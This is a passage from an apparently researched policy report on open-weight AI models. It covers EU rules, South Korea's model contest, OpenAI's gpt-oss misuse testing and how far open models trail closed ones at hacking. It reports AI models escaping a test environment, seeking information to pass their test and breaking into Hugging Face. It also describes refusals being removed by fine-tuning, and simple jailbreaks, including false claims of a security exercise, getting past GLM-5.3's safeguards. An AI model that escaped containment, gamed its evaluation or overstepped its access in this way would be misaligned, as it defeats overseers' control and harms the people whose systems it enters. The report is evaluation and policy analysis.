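A public laboratory could therefore build something like DeepSeek-V3 and keep the relief, but a frontier model would probably exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent of peak speed, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million. A final training run of $100 million, which is within Toner's range for a leading model, would therefore use about 7 × 10²⁵. Training on more data also increases the total. With the 45 trillion tokens that Thinking Machines used to pretrain Inkling, any model that used more than 37 billion weights per token would exceed the threshold.

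Above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission and may try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If that fails, it must produce the documentation after all, test the model against adversarial use, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act does not forbid publishing the weights, but some of these duties are poorly suited to open models. Protecting a file that anyone can download achieves little, and a developer may never hear of an incident involving someone else's copy.

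Losing the relief on paperwork would matter little to a public developer. The main burden would be testing, and the Swiss already do a fair amount of it. Before releasing Apertus 1.5, they made versions with the refusals removed, tested those for dangerous uses and gave outside evaluators access, because anyone can remove the refusals from a published model. Doing this thoroughly would cost little compared with a $100 million training run, so the threshold is not a good reason to avoid building a public frontier model.

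### Duties on companies that distill or modify a model

A company that trains a new student from scratch is the provider of that student. Under the Commission's guidelines, a language model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations. Training the largest Apertus student took 2.0 × 10²² operations, or 3.4 × 10²² including all those used to record the teacher's probabilities, so the general-purpose duties would not normally apply.

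The guidelines are even more lenient about fine-tuning an existing model. A company that does this becomes a provider only if its changes used more than a third of the computation that went into the original, and even then its duties as a provider cover only those changes. For the first 70-billion-weight Apertus, a third is about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of its 32-billion-weight Qwen student took around 2 × 10²¹, roughly a thousandth of that. Almost no one distilling at this scale will become a provider by accident. However, a company that puts the resulting model into a hiring tool, for example, has separate duties under the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

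Distillation makes training computation a less reliable measure of risk, because a student model can gain abilities with much less computation than its teacher needed. The Act partly addresses this by counting the computation used to generate synthetic training data. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on grounds other than computation, but it would first have to become aware of the model.

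### European money and its conditions

The EU also funds open models directly. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 universities, companies and computing centers, started in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. The total budget is about a quarter of what NSF and Nvidia gave Ai2, is spread across far more organizations, and has to pay for models that cover all the EU's official languages. The consortium's members have promised to release the models along with their data, code and evaluation methods.

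Computing grants are the other main route. In 2024 the Commission's Large AI Grand Challenge divided €1 million and 8 million chip-hours on public supercomputers among four European companies. In return, winners had to release their models under an open-source license for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. This condition was weak because a winner could meet it without releasing any weights. A model released under a non-commercial license would have failed the Commission's later test for an open model, and startups could not have built products on models distilled from it. Requiring Apache 2.0, the license the Swiss chose, would have cost the Commission nothing extra, although some companies might not have applied.

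### Sovereignty and the distance to the frontier

European officials and researchers usually defend this spending on grounds of sovereignty. They want to be able to keep using and improving AI regardless of what foreign companies and governments decide. EPFL's *Apertus* quotes Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, presenting the model as a blueprint for "trustworthy, sovereign, and inclusive" AI.

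Events in China have strengthened the argument. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers may not always be free to publish. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cited a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. According to CNAS (2026), the options included barring public release. Its commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats draft Chinese export controls as a sign that Beijing may be turning away from open weights. Such controls could not take away the copies Europeans already have, but those copies would become outdated, and a country that had only downloaded models would have nobody who knew how to train a replacement. Switzerland already has a team that has trained a 70-billion-weight model from scratch.

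The objection is that the Swiss model isn't very good. If Ticino wants to keep its documents on its own servers, it can run Gemma 4, which is smaller, scores higher, and has the same Apache 2.0 license. Control over data is a reason to use open weights, whoever made them. Apertus is also less independent than the word "sovereign" suggests, since it runs on Nvidia chips and was trained partly on answers generated by Llama and Qwen. Imanol Schlag, another of its leaders, told CSCS that the project is not about competing with private companies' frontier models. That is a sensible aim for the budget, but it means that a government that lost access to foreign models would be much worse off.

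Apertus has a documented training set and a team that answers to Swiss institutions, neither of which Gemma can offer. These advantages justify spending tens of millions of dollars, especially for translation and for research on how models learn. But Apertus is not a replacement for frontier models. Building one would require a budget several times larger and put the model above the EU's threshold. In the meantime, European governments could store the strongest open-weight models now available and distill from them, as Thinking Machines did with Kimi. Keeping a few terabytes on public servers costs almost nothing, but governments would have to save the models while they can still be downloaded.

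## South Korea's state-backed competition to build foundation models

South Korea gives public money to companies and makes them compete for it. In June 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT launched a contest to build foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The ministry supplies the chosen teams with computing power, data and help with staffing, and it eliminates teams in rounds. Teams must train their models from scratch and release them openly. One of the country's best-known AI companies lost its place under the from-scratch rule because it reused part of someone else's open model, a practice that supporters of open weights hope to encourage.

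### Money, teams and rounds

Fifteen consortia applied, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition Ignites for Sovereign AI Development*, and the ministry judged them on performance, openness and their effect on the wider industry. On August 4 it picked five. Their leaders were Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company; SK Telecom, a mobile operator; LG AI Research; NC AI, which grew out of a games company; and the startup Upstage.

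The program began with a budget of 200 billion won, The Asia Business Daily reported. That is about $150 million, close to what NSF and Nvidia gave Ai2, but it had to support five teams. Each team was to receive 2.8 billion won to acquire and process data, according to Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*. The ministry also promised 10 billion won of jointly purchased datasets and 20 billion won of broadcast video. Only three teams were to get chips in the first year, because the ministry had picked the other two, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, to rent chips to the program. Only Upstage applied for staffing support, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs*.

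*Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the ministry wants models that reach at least 95 percent of the performance of leading foreign ones. At a January briefing transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), officials said that LG and some other teams had reached 100 percent or more, but admitted that a gap remained with the best models in the world. The target is looser than it sounds because each team was measured against a model it had chosen itself. Officials intend to raise the target as foreign models improve, but teams would still have a reason to choose weaker models for comparison.

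| Date | Event | Teams remaining |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | The ministry chooses from 15 applicants | 5 |
| January 2026 | The first evaluation removes Naver Cloud and NC AI | 3 |
| Early 2026 | The ministry adds the startup Motif Technologies | 4 |
| August 2026 | The second evaluation removes Motif | 3 |
| February 2027 (planned) | The third evaluation chooses the finalists | 2 |

### What the teams must release

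Openness helped teams win a place because the ministry gave high scores for open-source policies as well as in-house development, according to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. All five winners promised terms that allow commercial use. In January 2026, Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said that the results should not become any single company's property and "must be contributed as open-source" (The Asia Business Daily, *Vice Minister Ryu Jemyung*).

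Neither Ryu nor his colleagues named a license at that briefing, so a team could adopt terms like Llama 2's, which allowed commercial use but not distillation into other language models, and fairly say it had kept its promise. Requiring Apache 2.0 or the MIT License would prevent this, although companies that sell AI services might object to helping their rivals.

### Why Naver Cloud lost its place

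The five teams presented their first models on December 30, 2025. Critics accused several teams of reusing parts of Chinese open-weight models. *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* describes plagiarism controversies over open-source code and over encoders from other models. An encoder converts images or sound into numbers that a language model can process alongside text.

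On January 15, the ministry announced that Naver Cloud had failed its independence test. Naver had stated in its technical report that its video and audio encoders used the weights of an existing open model. It had kept those weights frozen, meaning it did not train them further. Officials agreed that this raised no licensing problem, but they objected that the team had not trained that part of the model itself.

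Officials said at the briefing that the rule requires a team to start from freshly initialized weights and do the training itself. The team may use open-source software and standard designs such as the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models. *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports a stricter technical definition, which also requires the architecture, data and learning process to be the team's own. The ministry also assessed independence on policy and ethical grounds.

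Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones made up only a small part of the project. The ministry did not consider this reply, saying it came too late. Officials added that Naver had never asked about encoders in advance, although the application guidelines gave relevant examples. Yet at the same briefing they promised clearer standards for the next round, with points based on how much of the training a team had done itself. If the rule needed clarifying, Naver could have misread it in good faith.

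Upstage and SK Telecom also faced criticism but kept their places. Evaluators checked their technical reports and concluded that both had trained their own weights. They faulted how the companies had cited other people's work, which officials treated as an ethical rather than a technical shortcoming. NC AI left for an unrelated reason, a missed benchmark threshold, according to Digital Today's *Government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project*.

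The ministry had expected to lose only one team, so it invited any Korean company, including the two it had just eliminated, to apply for the vacant place. The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) reported that Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao all said they were not considering applying. The place went to Motif, which had not been selected in 2025.

### Learning from another model's outputs

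The officials' answers in January covered copied weights but not distillation. A distilled model would seem to pass under the rule as they explained it. A team could start from random weights, train on ordinary text, and then fine-tune the model on 800,000 worked solutions from R1. The result would contain none of R1's weights, and the team would have done all the training itself. But much of the model's reasoning ability would come from DeepSeek, which is arguably a greater dependence than borrowing an encoder.

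However, officials said they wanted the rule to stop teams from "free-riding" on other developers' training experience, and teams that distill a model do that at least as much as teams that copy an encoder. The stricter definition could also rule out distillation, since a foreign model's answers are hardly a team's own data.

A ban on distillation would be hard to enforce. It could also penalize teams that didn't intend to distill, because web pages collected for training can contain other models' answers, as the pages DeepSeek collected did. A better rule would allow distillation and require each team to disclose which models it distilled from. If the ministry gives no guidance, cautious teams will avoid a useful method that bolder teams use.

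### Reuse against independence

The economic argument for open weights also supports reusing an encoder. If Naver has to train a replacement, it uses scarce chips to produce something the public already has, when those chips could have gone into a part of the model where Korea had something to add. The program relies on the same argument when it requires teams to publish their models, because publication achieves little unless other companies build on the results.

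Ryu argues for independence as a way to build skill. A company can run and adapt a model from downloaded weights, but it learns little about how to train the next one. The same worry is partly why Europe funds models like Apertus. On this view, the public is paying for engineers to learn by repeating work that others have already done. Even if the first Korean encoder is worse than the free one, the engineers who built it will know how to build a better one.

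This is a good reason to fund training from scratch, but not a reason to exclude all borrowed parts from a finished model. Naver said it already had encoders of its own. The ministry could have asked for the training records of one of them to confirm that the team had the skill, then let Naver ship whichever encoder worked better. The graded scoring that officials proposed in January would be a step in this direction, since a team would lose points for a borrowed part rather than be disqualified.

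Training a model from scratch can also make it easier to distill legally, because no base model's license applies. But a funder has to check which teacher models the team used as well as where the weights came from, since Meta's naming rule may apply even to Apertus, a Swiss model trained from scratch.

Naver did not become more independent after it was excluded. In a later press release, it said it was basing its HyperCLOVA X models on Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nvidia's Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese ones, so Naver may now be learning indirectly from Chinese developers. Despite the exclusion, the government chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud in September 2026 to develop a cybersecurity model, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026).

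### Motif and the second evaluation

The second evaluation used the same three categories as the first: benchmarks (40 points), expert reviews (35) and user ratings (25). LG had led all three in January, according to The Investor, but in August a different team led each one. The ministry released the averages and the gaps between first and fourth place (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*).

| Category | Maximum | Average of four teams | Gap between first and fourth |
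|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Expert reviews | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| User ratings | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

Motif finished last overall and lost its place, even though its model had the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reported scores of 47 for Motif 3, 37 for Upstage's model, 35 for SK Telecom's and 31 for LG's. Motif was also a strong candidate by the project's own standard of independence, since judges praised it for designing its own architecture and tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens (Money Today, 2026).

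The scoring shows how this could happen. The index was worth only 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and a test by a government agency made up the other 15. If the ministry converted index scores to points in direct proportion, Motif's 16-point lead over LG earned it

25 × 16/100 = 4 points.

A five-point gap in user ratings would more than cancel that. The ministry had also raised the weight of usefulness in the expert reviews from 10 points to 15, so usefulness and user ratings together counted for as much as all the benchmarks. Officials said the teams had agreed to this beforehand (서, 2026, *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*).

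Motif filed an objection and asked for its detailed scores. Some people suspected teams of tuning their models to the benchmarks, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no evidence of systematic memorization. Votes from a panel of 185 members of the public accounted for 10 of the user points, and the ministry said they did not change the result. Weighing usefulness heavily is reasonable in a program meant to produce models that people will use. But the margins were so narrow that slightly different weights could have eliminated a different team, and the ministry's initial secrecy about scores made the decision harder to defend.

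The choice of judges also raised doubts. Of the eight evaluators who selected Motif for the vacant place, five had judged earlier stages of the contest, and three of those five had taken part in the round that removed Naver Cloud and NC AI. These figures came out at a parliamentary audit in October, according to *독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여* (최, 2026). *독파모 3차 평가 '블라인드' 전환하나…인프라 확보 착수* (이, 2026) reports that the government may hide the names of companies and models from the judges in the third evaluation.

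### Progress and use

SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion weights, up from 519 billion in its predecessor, and its average score across 14 benchmarks rose by 32.2 percentage points, according to 안 and 서 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, cites Stanford's AI Index, in which Korea ranked third in 2025 with eight notable models, behind the United States and China. The program chose its teams only in August of that year, so the ranking is weak evidence of the program's effect.

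Use has lagged behind, and efforts to expand it are mostly still plans. Upstage intends to put its model into the web portal Daum, and SK Telecom wants its own to be used across industry. Bae himself said that many Korean workplaces still run Chinese open-weight models and that the project's next goal should be AI that people choose to use (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"*). Those workplaces can already download strong models for free, so a Korean model has to be better at something they need.

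The three remaining teams now get about 1,000 chips each for six months, which the ministry values at 40 billion won per team. Each team therefore has roughly 4.4 million chip-hours, valued at almost $7 an hour. The main training run of the larger Apertus model used somewhat more chip time, though on different chips. Ryu has concluded that support on this scale cannot close the gap with the frontier.

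### A much larger program

The government therefore plans a separate frontier program with a budget of 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), more than 23 times the contest's original budget. Of this, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won is for training data, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. Companies must match the public money with private investment. The program should start in March 2027, a month after the contest chooses its two finalists, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

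Ryu said that companies and experts had advised the ministry to concentrate its resources instead of dividing them among teams. ATOM made the same argument in the United States, and the planned number of chips is about what it recommended for a single laboratory. Ryu considers it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies, but thinks Korea could come close to the best Chinese open models (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*).

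The terms of release may be harder to settle than the budget. The state will invest by buying shares, and a shareholder earns more if customers have to pay for access. Ryu also describes the planned model as a strategic asset for national security, which gives officials another reason to keep the weights private. In early October, the ministry had not settled the selection criteria, so it could still add a release requirement and a right to distill. It has a practical reason to do so, because a closed Korean model that only matched the best Chinese open models would give Korean companies little reason to switch. They can already download and modify the Chinese models and, in many cases, distill them.

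## OpenAI's gpt-oss and misuse testing before weights are released

South Korea may keep the weights of its planned frontier model private, partly for national security. OpenAI faced a similar decision in 2025 with gpt-oss, a pair of models with about 117 billion and 21 billion weights. It published both under Apache 2.0 on August 5. Before the release, it trained copies of the larger model for dangerous tasks to see how much harm a skilled attacker could do with it.

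### What a developer gives up

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts, repair safeguards that fail, and withdraw the model. It loses these options when it publishes the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges this and the risk that determined attackers could retrain the models to comply with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) adds that misuse of open-weight models is harder to trace.

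The loss of monitoring may matter as much as the loss of refusals. Anthropic has published accounts of criminals and spies using Claude to run hacking campaigns, and it knew about them only because it could see the traffic. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminal groups will gain most from hacking agents they can run privately, without any provider watching.

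### Marginal risk

Defenders of open weights judge a release by its marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, applied this idea in a report that compared open-weight models with closed models and other technologies. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting the release of weights, and recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act on it. The report predates R1 and every other model discussed in this section, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but developers and governments still use its method.

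The damage a release adds depends heavily on what would happen without it. Suppose a model lets attackers do $10 million of extra damage a month, and another developer will publish an equally capable model in five months. The release adds about $50 million of damage, because attackers would have had the same capability after that anyway. The figure is higher if other developers catch up sooner by distilling the released model.

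Small increases in risk can also accumulate. Suppose the danger threshold is 60 on some scale, the best open model scores 50, and each new release adds 3 points. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet the fourth release scores 62. A test of marginal risk therefore also needs an absolute limit.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker that is a technically skilled group with good training software, its own data and millions of dollars' worth of chip time, but without the expertise and computing power to build a comparable model from scratch. Expertise must be the main obstacle, because the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours to train. At $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, which such a group could afford.

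OpenAI made one copy of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests and trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser. It trained another copy on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text. It kept both copies private. OpenAI compared them with its closed model o3 and three open-weight models: a May 2025 update of DeepSeek's R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to approximate what a persistent attacker might get from the closed model.

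The biology copy scored lower than o3 on three of OpenAI's four internal tests and one point higher on the other. It usually scored highest among the open-weight models, though often by margins too small to distinguish from noise. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the copy scored about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points above R1 with a browser. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

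Training for hacking achieved much less. On professional-level challenges, the copy scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its gain over the ordinary gpt-oss was within the margin of error. Neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. Most failures occurred because the model misjudged how long commands would take, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches, rather than because it lacked security knowledge. This was weak reassurance, since developers were already working hard to fix these faults for ordinary programming.

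### The decision rule and its critics

To decide whether to release gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could train it to reach "High" capability under the company's safety framework. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that an attacker could not. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models in general. It decided the release would not, because at least one existing open model came close to the specially trained version of gpt-oss on most tests.

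SecureBio compared gpt-oss with R1, the strongest open model available when its tests began, and found that the biology copy generally did better. While the work was under way, Alibaba and Moonshot released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which were roughly level with the biology copy. These releases lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss, although the model itself had not changed. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a high level of risk without any single large jump, and say developers should consider absolute risk too.

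OpenAI asked SecureBio, the AI evaluator METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. They received an early draft and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI reports that they made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. It declined to rerun all the tests with better software around the model because it expected little gain. This is the most serious refusal, because Wallace and colleagues list simple software as a reason they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. They also list small training sets and the decision not to put filtered material back into the model.

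The comparison with other open models probably errs in the opposite direction, overstating how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI gave its own model hostile training and a browser but mostly tested the others as published. The release decision was reasonable on this evidence, but OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the final judgment on its own product. A government that pays for a model could use the same method but have an organization with no stake in the release run the tests.

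### How far open models trail in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a July 2026 estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. This lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools without safeguards.

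AISI used 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and several simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made a separate comparison in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The GLM models come from the Chinese company Z.ai. The research group Epoch AI uses an index that combines several cyber benchmarks, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports the result for the newer GLM-5.3.

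| Tester | Open-weight model | What was compared | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber capability | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

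The estimates are fairly close given how different the tests are. They don't establish that the gap is still closing, because Epoch's later figure is at the top of AISI's range and uses a different method. AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence than its short-task results, and says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not tune its setup for them. The simulated networks also had no active defenders.

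At list prices, a long run on a simulated network cost AISI's testers about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot published its weights. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack, Kimi reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts. A second test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

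### GLM-5.3 and a two-week delay

Z.ai took more precautions with GLM-5.3 in August. It had trained the model to find security flaws by having it practice in controlled environments. The company then held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, while only selected security partners could use the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. Critics quoted by Baptista and Chen pointed out that such safeguards are harder to enforce once others can download and alter the model.

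GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak even before anyone altered the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work for Anthropic, which sells a competing model, but Epoch AI had a similar experience. Its researchers told GLM-5.3 that their work was a security exercise, and it never refused.

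Epoch tested whether the model could turn published security fixes into attacks on people who had not yet received the update. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox tested, using about $1,000 of computing for each. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) explain in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that preparing the experiment cost more than $100,000 and that similar attacks on Chrome failed. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm has seen so far from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

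Closed models have improved since then. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off had beaten the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. That network has stronger defenses than the one Kimi K3 attacked and no deliberately planted way in. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, one could reach this level in the first half of 2027.

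For a public program, these findings make the timing of a release more important than its openness. A model like Olmo or Apertus adds almost no danger, because much stronger models are already free to download. A government that published a frontier model's weights on launch day would leave defenders no head start. It could preserve most of that head start by withholding the weights until open models elsewhere scored similarly on dangerous tasks, but Z.ai's two-week delay is too short for that.

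### Filtering the training data

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model and teaches the model not to share it. A developer can instead remove text containing that knowledge from the training data, so that the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data stripped of text that could help someone build a biological weapon. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with no observed loss of ability elsewhere. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times what safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. This is a large improvement, but not a permanent barrier. DeepSeek's distillation set was 14 times as long as the hostile fine-tuning set, though text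 on weapons is harder to collect than solved mathematics problems.

O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. A search tool could also provide that information. Filtering therefore protects least against attackers who already have good sources, and most against novices who wouldn't know what to look for.

Light filtering may do very little. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several other biology datasets by about half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. Heavier filtering could still work if a model can learn a subject from half the usual text but not from almost none.

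It's hard to see how filtering training data could work for hacking. Hacking relies largely on ordinary programming skills, and gpt-oss failed the network tests mostly because it lacked general competence. Removing enough code from the training data to keep a model from helping hackers would also make it useless to programmers, who are among its main users.

A funder has to decide before training begins whether to filter the data, so the grant agreement should cover filtering rather than leaving it to a review just before release. A fully open project could still publish the data it kept, but it would need to make an exception to its usual openness and withhold the list of documents it removed, because that list would show people who want to misuse the model what to read.

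### Whether openness helps defenders or attackers

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the American company that hosts most open-weight models, and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The security team first tried to analyze the intruder's more than 17,000 actions with closed frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because the logs were full of attack commands. The company complained that closed models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" (Fortune, 2026). According to SC Media, the team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines.

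The intruder was a pair of OpenAI models, one of them unreleased. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that they had escaped a test environment and searched for information that would help them pass the test. An open model had helped defend against this attack by closed models.

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but it had a real problem. Analyzing an attack involves much of the same material as preparing one, so a safeguard strict enough to stop criminals will sometimes also keep victims from investigating. An open model also let the company keep stolen credentials and internal logs on its own servers.

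*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that two closed providers, OpenAI and Anthropic, let organizations register for access to their most capable cyber models. Fasano and colleagues credit Anthropic's program with finding more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Registration is only a partial answer, though, because a small company in the middle of a break-in may not have registered. Z.ai also argued at the launch of GLM-5.3 that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have such tools.

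Nathan Lambert has been one of the more prominent skeptics about cyber risk from open models. Earlier in the fall of 2026, he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking-capable model it restricted in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and little had visibly changed more than a month after its weights were released. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it, and he doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive change in how the industry maintains software.

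The number of disclosures in a month doesn't settle whether open models help attackers more than defenders. Attackers may keep a successful break-in secret for a long time, and a surge in disclosures can mean that defenders are finding more flaws. The count also doesn't show whether either side used open models. Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance, even though their experiment favored the attacker.

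Broad access to AI may not favor defenders in biology. An open letter signed by many technology companies in July argued that such access helps defenders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that the opposite seemed at least as likely, citing pandemic viruses. He argued that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defense takes years in the best case. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

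This argument is persuasive, but it doesn't establish how close open models are to the danger Amodei describes. A software company can write a fix in a day and send it to millions of computers within a week, while a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Hugging Face's experience and AISI's estimate of the cyber lag are therefore weak evidence about biology. AISI found in an earlier report that leading models already outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, and it put open models four to eight months behind in general ability. Practical obstacles remain, such as getting materials and handling them safely, but the reassuring biology results for gpt-oss are now well out of date.

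A sensible release rule would treat hacking and biology differently. A funder could accept some added hacking risk if defenders had time to prepare first. For biology, it should set a fixed limit and apply it even when rival models have already crossed it, since defenders can't catch up in a few months.

### What distillation adds to the risk

Distillation makes a capability cheaper to run and easier to hide. At one byte per weight, R1 takes up about 671 gigabytes and needs a rack of specialized chips. A 32-billion-weight model distilled from it takes up 32 gigabytes and fits on a single chip. That difference would matter to someone planning many simultaneous attacks. Attackers can already rent computers, though, or use small models that developers publish directly, such as the smaller gpt-oss model, which runs on 16 gigabytes of memory.

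Shrinking a model may reduce some dangers more than others. DeepSeek's smallest student kept much of R1's skill at mathematics but did poorly on graduate science questions. Wallace and colleagues suggest that many harmful capabilities depend more on combining knowledge about the world than on reasoning. If so, small students should lose more of a teacher's biological risk than of its hacking ability, though the mathematics and science scores are only indirect evidence of this.

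A student model doesn't automatically inherit its teacher's safeguards. If it is trained on the teacher's solutions to mathematics problems, the training data contains no refusals to copy, so its developer must add safety training separately, as Thinking Machines evidently did with Inkling. Knowledge filtered out of the teacher's training data is more reliably absent from the student, because the teacher can't pass on what it never learned, but the student's base model may have learned it from other sources.

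A closed model's refusals can also leave gaps in the models distilled from it. The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than its general ability would predict. If Moonshot trained it on answers from American models that refuse hacking tasks, there were few such answers to copy. But the allegation that Moonshot distilled Claude is disputed, and the company may simply have put less effort into security training. GLM-5.3 acquired its hacking skills through practice, so refusals by closed models can at most slow a determined developer.

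Legal permission to distill matters much less for misuse than the release of the weights. Criminals ignore licenses, so a right to distill would give them little they didn't already have. The main exception is a large student model whose developer adds a lot of further training. Inkling outscored its teacher on several tests, so testing a public teacher model would not reveal the limits of every model derived from it. Developers working on that scale should run their own misuse tests before they publish, even if the teacher passed.

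## US government tests of DeepSeek and what evaluators learn from weights

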